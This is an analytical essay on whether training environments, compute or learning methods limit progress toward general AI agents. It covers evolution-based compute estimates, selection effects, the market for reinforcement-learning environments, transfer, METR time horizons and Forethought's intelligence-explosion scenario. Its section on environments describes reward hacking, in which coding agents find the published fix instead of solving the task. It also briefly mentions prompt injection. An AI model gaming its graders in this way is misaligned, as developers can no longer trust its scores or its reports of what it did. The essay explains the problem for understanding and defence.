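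A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so Shulman and Bostrom's speeds can be turned into totals and set beside the others.

| Estimate | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, published low end | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end recalculated | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper limit from energy | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Largest known AI training run (xAI's Grok 4, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |

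The last figure comes from Epoch AI. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times as large. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, they would reach that total in about 20 years. But much of this growth has come from spending more on each run, and budgets can't keep growing like that for two decades. If budgets stayed the same and the computing power available for a given price doubled every two years, reaching the total would take about 95 years.

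These totals cover only brains, and animals also need a world to live in. The estimates Ahuja and Schmidt collected for simulating that world range from about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible here, to 10⁶⁰ FLOP for the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Something in between seems more sensible. Suppose the designers used as much compute for the world as Cotra estimates for the brains, 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Spread over the Earth's surface, that gives every plot of ten metres by ten about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second, roughly the power of a games console from the 2010s. A world as detailed as a video game would therefore only double the total compute. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that copying nature closely would be the best way to evolve intelligence anyway.

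### Why evolution's total may be far too high

Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Some of it shaped the basic chemistry that people share with yeast, and some went into the ongoing contest between parasites and immune systems.

Even in animals with brains, selection often worked against intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous place an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it cannot use the effect of one mutation to predict that of a similar one. A designer could avoid all of this and give the candidates a smooth series of increasingly difficult tests. Population sizes are another likely source of waste, since the number of nematodes depends on how much food there is, not on what would make the search efficient.

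Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they know of no good way to narrow this down. This uncertainty badly weakens the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because the gap between Cotra's total and Grok 4's training run is about 14 orders of magnitude, which falls within that range. A saving of 10 would still leave a run 20,000 times as large as Grok 4's. A saving of 25 would cut Cotra's total to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a good laptop could do in a few hours. That can't be right, because researchers have run much bigger evolutionary searches without getting anything like a general agent.

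Cotra argues from existing systems that training is much more efficient than natural selection. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft*, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which by her estimate is less than animal brains performed in one second of evolution. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. By the same estimate, Grok 4's training run used about as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution.

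AlphaStar is reasonable evidence that modern training beats natural selection at producing a particular skill. Grok 4 is a less fair comparison, because it learned from text that people wrote, and evolution had to produce those people first. Cotra estimated about a 10% chance that a rerun on evolution's scale would be too small with 2020 methods.

### Every observer finds that evolution succeeded

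Both arguments rely on premise 2, which infers that producing intelligence was not hard for evolution from the fact that evolution did it. Shulman and Bostrom test this inference with two possible worlds. In one, intelligence develops on most planets that have life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that intelligence develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets. In either world, every civilisation that wonders how intelligence arose will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, because the planets where evolution failed have nobody to ask the question.

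This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only worlds containing observers are ever observed. It resembles judging the odds of a lottery by interviewing only winners, who all bought a winning ticket whether the odds were one in ten or one in a billion.

The effect also changes how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. If only one Earth-like planet in a million produces intelligence, a genetic algorithm would have to repeat Earth's history about a million times, which raises Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction of up to this size among the criticisms of her estimate. If the odds are one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no computer could ever run enough repetitions.

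### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main methods with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this finds that their room is one of the first ten. How likely is heads?

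Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". Before they see their room number, they should consider heads and tails equally likely. A person is certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but has only a 1% chance of being in one if it landed tails. Someone who finds they are in one of those rooms should therefore consider heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives heads a probability of 100/101.

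The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that a person's existence is evidence for worlds with more people. Tails produces 100 times as many people, so before seeing the room number the person should think tails 100 times as likely. The number then favours heads by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so heads has a probability of one half.

SSA supports the sceptic when applied to evolution. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them find that evolution succeeded, whether they live in the easy world or the hard one. So someone who thought the two worlds equally likely would still think so after learning that humans evolved.

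SIA gives almost the opposite answer. The easy world contains 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so it becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Even if biologists had evidence that favoured the hard world by a trillion trillion to one, the easy world would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ times as likely.

SIA favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but only up to a point, because it counts only observers who see what we see. Our planet took 4.5 billion years to produce us, and we have found no sign of aliens. If intelligence always arose quickly, few civilisations would be as late as ours, and an earlier one might have settled Earth before we could evolve. Under SIA, intelligence could therefore still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

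Many people distrust SIA because it lets them reach strong conclusions before examining any fossils. It also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. The weakness of SSA is that its answers can depend on who belongs in the reference class, and there is no agreed way to decide. Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between them. A reader who accepts SIA can grant premise 2 almost immediately, while one who prefers SSA has to look in the biological record for evidence that the selection effect can't distort.

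### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers must find that each step towards their own intelligence happened once in their ancestry, but nothing guarantees that it happened again elsewhere, so a repeat can be evidence that the step evolves easily. Suppose a biologist thinks it equally likely that echolocation (finding objects by their echoes) evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours. Humans didn't need bats in order to evolve, so finding that bats echolocate makes the 100% possibility 100 times as likely as the 1% possibility.

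Several distant relatives of humans are clever. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, also use tools, and researchers have compared their abilities with those of apes.

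This is good evidence against the idea that learning, memory and tool use were extraordinarily unlikely once simple nervous systems existed. It is weaker evidence about human-level intelligence, because a crow's brain may work in a way that could never be extended to science or algebra, much as a chess program can't be extended to other kinds of work.

The clever animals also share much of any luck that humans had. They live on the same planet, and according to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, in their common ancestor. If large-brained land animals became possible only after an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, then elephants, crows and people all benefited from the same accident. Shared advantages like these can be hard to notice. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages with very different designs, but they all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already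 had.

No second species has reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is hard to evolve. People have driven many large animals extinct, including all the other hominids, and occupy the niche that another technological species would need. The first species to reach that level may usually prevent a second from doing so, in which case nearly every civilisation will be alone on its planet even if intelligence is easy to evolve.

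### Counting hard steps

The timing of evolution is also evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that there is no reason to expect the typical time intelligence takes to evolve to be close to the time a planet stays habitable. It could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we would expect to have appeared early in Earth's habitable period, but we appeared near the end, since the warming Sun will boil away the oceans in a little over a billion years. A typical time much longer than Earth's habitable period fits better, and would mean that most planets like ours never produce intelligence.

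The economist Robin Hanson illustrates another use of timing with a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly everybody fails, and we hear only about the successes. In a successful run, the three hardest locks take about the same time, roughly a quarter of an hour each, because nobody who spent longer on any of them would have finished. The time left at the end is also about as long as one hard lock takes.

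On Earth, a "hard step" is one that would take longer than the planet's whole habitable lifetime on average. If intelligence needed n hard steps, one after another, the chance of finishing them all by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the share that have already succeeded by time t is therefore

(t/T)ⁿ.

About four-fifths of Earth's habitable period has passed, so t/T is 0.8. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would have succeeded at least as early as ours. With twenty steps the share is about 1%, and with a hundred it is about one in five billion. So there were probably only a handful of hard steps.

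The result depends on how much time Earth had left. A billion years is best seen as an upper limit, since another disaster could have ended the period sooner, especially for large animals. If only 300 million years had remained, more than a quarter of successful planets with twenty hard steps would have succeeded as early as ours did.

Timing is the strongest evidence about the most recent steps. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last one produced human intelligence. The other six would fall roughly at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them happened in the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,500, or less than 1%. In this model, almost certainly at most one extremely unlikely event separates people from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees.

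But one such event would be enough to make intelligence rare, and its timing can't show how unlikely it was. Among successful runs, a lock that takes a million years to open on average opens in about the same time as one that averages ten hours. The model also leaves out dead ends. If a poor design for nervous systems appears quickly on most planets and occupies every niche, a better design can't get established, and the few planets that avoid this will have histories that look ordinary.

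Where evolution needed luck matters a lot to AI developers. If the hard steps were the origin of life and the first complex cells, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe without being hard to engineer, because developers don't have to repeat those steps. Only luck in the design of brains, or in the conditions that favoured them, would suggest that intelligence is hard to engineer. The clever animals and the timing both count against a long series of lucky accidents while brains were evolving, so premise 2 looks fairly plausible for the part of evolution that developers need to match. The evidence is thinnest for the last stretch, from the intelligence of elephants and apes to that of people.

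### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised a version of this problem that is closer to how developers work. He asked whether a powerful network trained in a particular environment would become a general agent or learn only narrow skills that earn a high score there.

Under the easy paths hypothesis, a general agent would do far better than a narrow one in many environments, and ordinary training in those environments leads steadily towards it. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare. An environment may not reward generality, as in chess, where a narrow program can play perfectly well. In other environments, a general agent may score higher, but training never finds it because each small change away from the narrow skills lowers the score.

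Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because of the history of AI. Researchers had expected chess to require general intelligence, but work on chess, Go and *StarCraft* produced programs that were each good at one game. He argued that a selection effect weakens the evidence from human evolution, in which general intelligence arose without anybody designing the environment. Intelligent beings will always find that their own ancestors lived in a suitable environment, however rare such environments are.

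He also listed features of human history that may have mattered, including large groups, cooperative hunting, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and a voice capable of speech. If general intelligence required nearly all of them together, an environment that produces it would be difficult to design.

Ngo proposed a thought experiment to see how common suitable environments are. Every animal species gets a brain with as many neurons as a human's, which weighs no more than its old brain and uses no energy. The animals' bodies stay the same, but the organisation of their brains evolves for a hundred million years or so without human interference. Ngo asked how many species would end up able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws.

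If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many animal species should develop it. Ngo expected that most would not. Some are too solitary to need communication, many have no limbs that could use complex tools, and others would soon become so good at catching prey that more intelligence would help them little. Nearly all would gain some new ability, but probably a narrow one suited to their way of life.

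The thought experiment is useful because it removes the drawbacks of a large brain, a common explanation for why intelligence is rare, and so isolates the question of what an environment rewards. But it relies on intuition, and someone impressed by octopuses could reasonably expect a different result. Ngo adds that the selection effect still partly applies. Chimpanzees would probably succeed if humans did, because they share most of our evolutionary history, and even distant species may share some ancient advantage with us, such as sexual selection, that an AI system's training would lack.

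Byrnes replied with his point about culture, which is that AI systems, unlike early humans, can learn from existing language and ideas. He noted that GPT-3 had picked up many human-like concepts just by predicting text.

Ngo accepted this and added it to his essay. The point weakens the thought experiment as a guide to AI, since two of the obstacles he imagined for other animals, solitary lives and lack of language, don't arise for a system that learns from human writing. He still doubted that text would be enough. He thought that teaching a model to reason about science in a general way might take thousands or millions of example theories, and that simulated worlds were far from allowing the flexible handling of objects that made tools worthwhile for our ancestors.

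They also disagreed about why GPT-3 reasoned so poorly. Byrnes blamed the transformer and the way it learned, and expected some future architecture to become a general agent when trained on the same text. Ngo thought GPT-3 was a little like Deep Blue, because it did its task well without much reasoning. This suggested that the task didn't require much, so a better architecture trained on it might reason just as poorly. Developers have since greatly improved their models' reasoning while keeping the transformer and adding environments with verifiers, which is closer to what Ngo expected.

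## Are training environments what limits agents today?

Ngo worried that good training environments might be rare, so he expected progress towards general agents over the coming decades to depend heavily on how well people designed them. Most forecasters were focusing on compute and algorithms instead. He suggested imagining that researchers suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much compute. If they wouldn't know what to train on, environments would become the bottleneck unless someone worked on them in the meantime.

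A critic replied that researchers had no such problem. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked an accurate simulator. Learning systems still did badly at some of the 57 standard Atari games, and hundreds more games would not have helped. GPT-3's developers had not trained on all their text once. The critic doubted that anyone would ever have so much computing power that inventing hard enough tasks became the main difficulty.

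Ngo answered that his claim was mostly about the future and was much weaker as a description of 2020. GPT-3 then moved him towards the critic's view. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had expected general AI to take longer than many of his colleagues did, partly because suitable environments might be rare. After seeing how many things GPT-3 could do, he thought it more likely that designing an environment would not be very hard. Ngo agreed that environments seemed to matter less than he had thought.

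That was a sensible reaction to pretraining, because web text covers thousands of skills and nobody had to design it as a training environment. Reinforcement learning with verifiers made design important again, since someone has to supply each problem and a way to score the answers. By 2025, AI developers were paying outside companies to invent harder tasks, which the critic had found difficult to imagine.

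### What an environment contains

For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. For a coding agent, an environment is usually a packaged copy of a software project, with the operating system and tools needed to run it. The copy comes from a point in the project's history when some bug was still there. The agent is told to fix the bug, and can read and edit files and run commands.

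The verifier, which environment builders call a grader, then runs two groups of tests. Some tests failed before the fix and have to pass now. Others passed before and still have to pass, so the agent can't repair one feature by breaking another.

An environment for a computer-using agent might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program, a travel site or a financial data terminal. The agent might start with a raw table of sales and have to summarize revenue by region, and the grader compares its file with a reference solution. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment more often has a single task, because setting up another project is easy.

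Most of the difficulty lies in making the score trustworthy. The people Barber and Denain consulted worried most about reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task. A coding agent may find the published fix online or in later versions of the project that the builders forgot to remove. Builders often need many rounds of testing and repair before the grader is reliable.

They also have to get the difficulty right. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

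1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2 or 3% of its attempts at a task. At a 2% success rate, about 73% of batches of 64 attempts include a success. At 0.1%, only 6% do, and the rest are wasted. When no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second expert tries it without seeing the solution. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, developers may replace the task with harder ones.

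Many environments fall short of these standards. One researcher told Barber and Denain that sellers often have AI write a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of bug-fixing problems, and that a check of 138 of them found serious faults in 59.4%. The other problems may have been better, but people had already screened the whole set once.

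### What developers pay

Prices depend on how realistic the environment is and how rare the expertise is. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* lists more than 35 companies in the business and gives the price of a simple website copy. The lawyer's rate comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The prices of recorded work come from 硅星人Pro and are converted from yuan. The rest are from Barber and Denain.

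| What a developer buys | Usual price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
| One record of what a user did in an app | about $150 to $440 |
| One complete recording of a piece of work | about $1,500 |
| One hour of a lawyer's time | $400 |

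OpenAI has bought hundreds of the simple website copies, which at this price would cost only a few million dollars. AI developers spend far more on expert labour. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor, a company that hires specialists to write and grade training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models. Roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. Even if all of them earned the lawyer's $400 an hour, their share would pay for about a million hours of work in those six months.

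Mercor has also begun buying the internal records of start-ups that have closed or been sold. According to 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), the records include code, emails, chat messages and recorded meetings, and offers run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such records can reveal the undocumented procedures that Depue thought no learning method could replace.

Estimates of spending on training data and environments vary. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts the industry's spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions a year on coding and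 computer-use environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) reports that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

These budgets don't show that environments matter little. OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. A company with that budget that also spent $1 billion on environments could double the latter by giving up about 5% of its research compute. If companies aren't making that trade, either compute is still the better investment or more money wouldn't quickly buy more good environments.

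People in the business mostly give the latter reason. Barber and Denain heard that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard, partly because some contractors secretly use AI to do the work. Some kinds of experts are scarce, though. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments that teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. He told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists in these attacks to hire, and that building too quickly produces "slop". Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Sherwin Wu also noted a shortage of suppliers able to keep up with the leading developers.

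Buyers have responded by becoming more selective. According to 硅星人Pro, developers now remove a purchased dataset from a training run to see what difference it made, and they drop suppliers whose data turn out to be messy.

### The case that environments are the bottleneck

The most direct argument that training environments limit agents comes from Mechanize, a company that sells them. Its founders, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, compare AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3 in *Sweatshop data is over* (2025). AlphaGo Zero used more compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They attribute the difference mainly to the training data, and they expect that developers who enlarge their models without improving their environments will repeat the mistake of training too narrowly.

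They also argue that today's environments reward the wrong thing. Coding tools have learned mainly to pass simple tests, so they often fail at work the tests don't cover. An engineer who runs a company's servers has to prevent failures, keep out attackers and plan for growth, and an environment for that job would have to check all three. A simple scoring program can't determine whether an AI system would be a good lawyer.

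Mechanize's founders profit if developers believe this, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. But some independent evidence supports them on coding. One researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain that solutions that pass the same tests can differ greatly in how well they are designed. The comparison with GPT-3 supports Mechanize less well. GPT-3 gained a broad range of skills by training on text that cost almost nothing per skill, while environments built by experts at $1,000 a task are a much more expensive way to gain that range.

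The same three founders estimated what it costs to train on a task in Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, and expected an attempt to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of using Grok 4, one training run would spend

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

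on each task. If a developer reuses each task five times, the total is $2,400. Paying only $100 for the task would then be a false economy, because a faulty task would waste $2,400 of compute.

This estimate is rough. The $15 is the price customers pay, which may be well above the developer's cost of running its computers. On the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one estimate for a hard software task was $10 to $1,000, and a reader replied that this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. The argument is also a reason to care about task quality, but it is not evidence that tasks limit progress more than compute does. At $2,400 for compute and about $1,000 for the task, compute is still the larger expense.

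### Does training on one task help with others?

How serious a shortage of environments is depends mostly on transfer, meaning how far training on some tasks improves performance on others. Suppose a general office agent needs S skills and each takes n tasks to learn. Building a task costs b, training on it costs c, and training on one skill is enough to teach g skills on average, including the skill itself. The total cost is

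(S / g) × n × (b + c).

Assume that an agent needs 10,000 skills, with 1,000 tasks for each, and that each task costs $1,000 to build and $2,400 to train on. The total is $34 billion if nothing transfers between skills (g = 1), and $3.4 billion if learning one skill also teaches nine others (g = 10). These inputs are invented, but they suggest that the largest companies could pay for general office skills even if transfer were poor. Finding enough experts would be harder. If each task takes an expert ten hours to write, ten million tasks would occupy 50,000 full-time workers for a year, and developers already struggle to supervise the experts they have.

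One could measure transfer by training a model only on spreadsheet tasks and testing it on web browsing. Suppose its success rate at browsing rises from 40% to 46%, while training directly on browsing would have raised it to 70%. Transfer then provides 6 of the 30 possible points, or a fifth of the gain. Developers run similar tests on data they buy, but they have little reason to publish the results, so most of the public evidence about leading models is indirect.

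Some evidence suggests that transfer is limited. One seller of environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't carry over as well to other abilities. He gave no figures, and he would gain if developers bought other kinds of task. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes how data companies advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. Paying for such specific work suggests that general skills don't transfer perfectly, but transfer could still be good if the specialists' examples improve the last few percent of performance on a common task.

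Recent progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training and a program can check the answers. It finds none on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not emphasised. Weak transfer from training to other kinds of tasks would produce this pattern. However, the WeirdML records include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real speed-up.

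The best evidence for broad transfer is probably ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle-like games that an agent has to work out without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for that model. A system that had learned only narrow skills should do badly on games it had never seen. But the score doesn't show how much of the ability came from training on similar games, and even inventive games are small worlds with clear goals.

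In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments with much smaller networks, an inherited skill sped up learning on one new task and slowed it on another, so transfer probably depends on what the tasks have in common. This fits the advice of a researcher Barber and Denain consulted, who wants the tasks in a training set to draw on shared skills.

Strong results within a field are often mistaken for transfer to other fields. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, presents large gains on legal tasks after modest training in an environment that lawyers helped to build. These gains are a reason to expect that an accounting environment would teach accounting, but they don't show whether the legal training improved the model's accounting.

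### What agents can do now

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by estimating its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people. The best public model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

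The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error as large as the difference between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would put the new figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

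The same proportional increase in how long a task takes people also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

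A larger problem is that the test tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when testers judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. This supports Mechanize's complaint about simple tests.

Internal figures from AI companies also suggest a gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate. The estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks models handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. An estimate of ten hours would thus correspond to about 18 minutes of real work at OpenAI. The estimates are extrapolated from other scores, which may account for some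 of the difference.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two top models on Epoch AI's capability index.

Models do worst where the work calls for judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents conduct open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

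### Too few environments or the wrong method?

This gap could exist because developers haven't yet built environments for open-ended work, or because current reinforcement learning can't learn well from the feedback such work provides. Each explanation seems right for different kinds of work.

Tasks such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record are good candidates for more training environments, because builders can copy the software and a program can check whether the right entry is in the right place. Developers are buying many such environments, and agents are getting better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. More environments probably explain only part of the improvement, since the new model differs in many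 other ways.

Designing a useful test of AI systems is harder to turn into a training environment, because an expert has to judge each attempt. If each judgment takes an hour and costs $400, scoring 64 attempts at a task in each of five training runs would cost $128,000, over fifty times the $2,400 that Erdil and colleagues estimate for compute. Some developers already have a language model score attempts using an expert's checklist instead. But a model that judges arguments worse than people do will reward some bad work, and training will teach the agent to produce more of it.

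Other work gives feedback too late. A scientist may need months to learn whether a research direction was good. The reader who replied on the Redwood Research blog guessed that developers want on the order of 100 updates from a task. If each update had to wait a month for results, 100 of them would take more than eight years, even if all the attempts for each update ran at once. A simulation could run faster, but its builders would have to know in advance which research directions succeed.

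Some judgement seems to carry over from checkable work, because Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. If this transfer is strong, developers may never need environments for most open-ended jobs. If it is weak, more environments of the present kind won't be enough, because training in them takes too many scored attempts. A hundred updates from batches of 64 would take 6,400 attempts at choosing a research direction, whereas a doctoral student usually learns to choose a reasonable one after a handful of projects and some advice.

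## Could AI-designed learning methods remove the need for data?

An AI system that learned as quickly as that doctoral student would need far fewer environments and far less expert judgement. Forethought thinks AI systems will probably work out how to build one. Its essay of September 2026 describes a path from today's models to the automation of most work:

1. Developers enlarge their models and collect more data until AI systems match people at AI research.
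2. These systems improve AI software inside a data centre, and each improvement helps them make the next one sooner. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion, because the stock of chips stays roughly constant.
3. The improvements include a learning method that needs no more real-world examples than a person does.
4. Developers record people at work for a few months, and AI systems learn most jobs from the recordings.

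Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

AI matches people at research, as defined here, when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The two have different strengths, so together they might do ten times as much research work as the people alone. Experiments also need compute, which would hardly grow. If labour and compute matter equally, ten times the labour multiplies the speed of software progress by 10^0.5, or about 3. Software is only one source of AI progress, so Forethought estimates that overall progress would be about twice as fast.

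AI systems could develop the new learning method in several ways. They might improve training from random weights, though Forethought is unsure this would be enough, because nobody knows how much more data-efficient such training has become. They might extend in-context learning by giving models a memory made of their own internal signals instead of words. They could also turn a few real examples into a lot of synthetic data, or try many new designs at once.

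### Do learning methods transfer better than trained models?

AI systems in a data centre would develop their learning method on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and games. The method might then fail in an office or a factory, since trained models often do badly on unfamiliar kinds of work. Forethought answers that learning methods transfer well even though the models they produce transfer poorly, which is the key premise of its argument.

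Three main examples suggest that a learning method can work in more than one domain. AlphaZero's method learned chess, shogi and Go, although each trained network could play only its own game. Google designed the transformer for language, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory.

Developers can also deliberately look for learning methods that transfer to new tasks, which natural selection could not do. They could develop a method on coding and mathematics problems, test it on *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and a few real jobs, and keep revising it until it worked on all of them.

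The human example has the same weakness as the argument from evolution's success. Evolution also produced the learning methods of crows and octopuses, and neither does science. Only a species whose learning transferred to science could use itself as an example. So humans show that a learning method can transfer this far, but not that most methods would.

The transformer example has a different weakness. When Google researchers trained a plain transformer to recognise images in 2020, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million images. It overtook them only somewhere between 14 million and 300 million images. Later training recipes closed much of the gap, which gives some support to Forethought's plan of testing and revising. But the method had at first transferred to images without its efficiency, which steps 3 and 4 require.

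### Recording the world's jobs

Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI systems would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. If a person takes three years to master the job, that is about 100 times as much experience as one person needs. A learner 100 times less efficient than a person could therefore still master the job, if watching were as useful as doing. Step 4 then requires human-level efficiency mainly for jobs that few people do. Forethought expects AI systems to learn those by following the person who does them, as an apprentice would.

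Such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods, according to Transformer, so automating even common jobs would require at least some of the progress in step 3.

Companies might also refuse to share their data, because their knowledge often keeps them ahead of competitors. Forethought expects AI developers to offer very high prices, or to train a system on one company's data and let only that company use it. But an example in its footnotes shows how such deals could fail. Three companies in the sandwich business each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the company that held out takes $4 because the others can't do without it. An equal split of $9 gives each company $3, so each would rather be the one that holds out. The two that sold would be left with $1 between them, less than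 the $2 they made before, so they may not sell either.

### Would a shortage of data stop the acceleration?

Forethought makes two concessions about the explosion itself. One is that AI systems would have little data about their own inventions. Current models understand the transformer because people have written so much about it, but no such body of writing would exist for techniques, programming languages or ways of organising research that AI systems had just invented. AI systems could therefore match people at today's methods, then fall behind again once they replaced those methods. They can fill part of the gap with synthetic text, but generating it takes compute.

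The other concession is about data quality. So far, developers have improved their data using skills that people already have, for example by filtering out bad text or hiring experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have to construct better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking at length about each one. Forethought thinks this is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Experts already write tasks that they could not solve themselves but whose solutions they can check.

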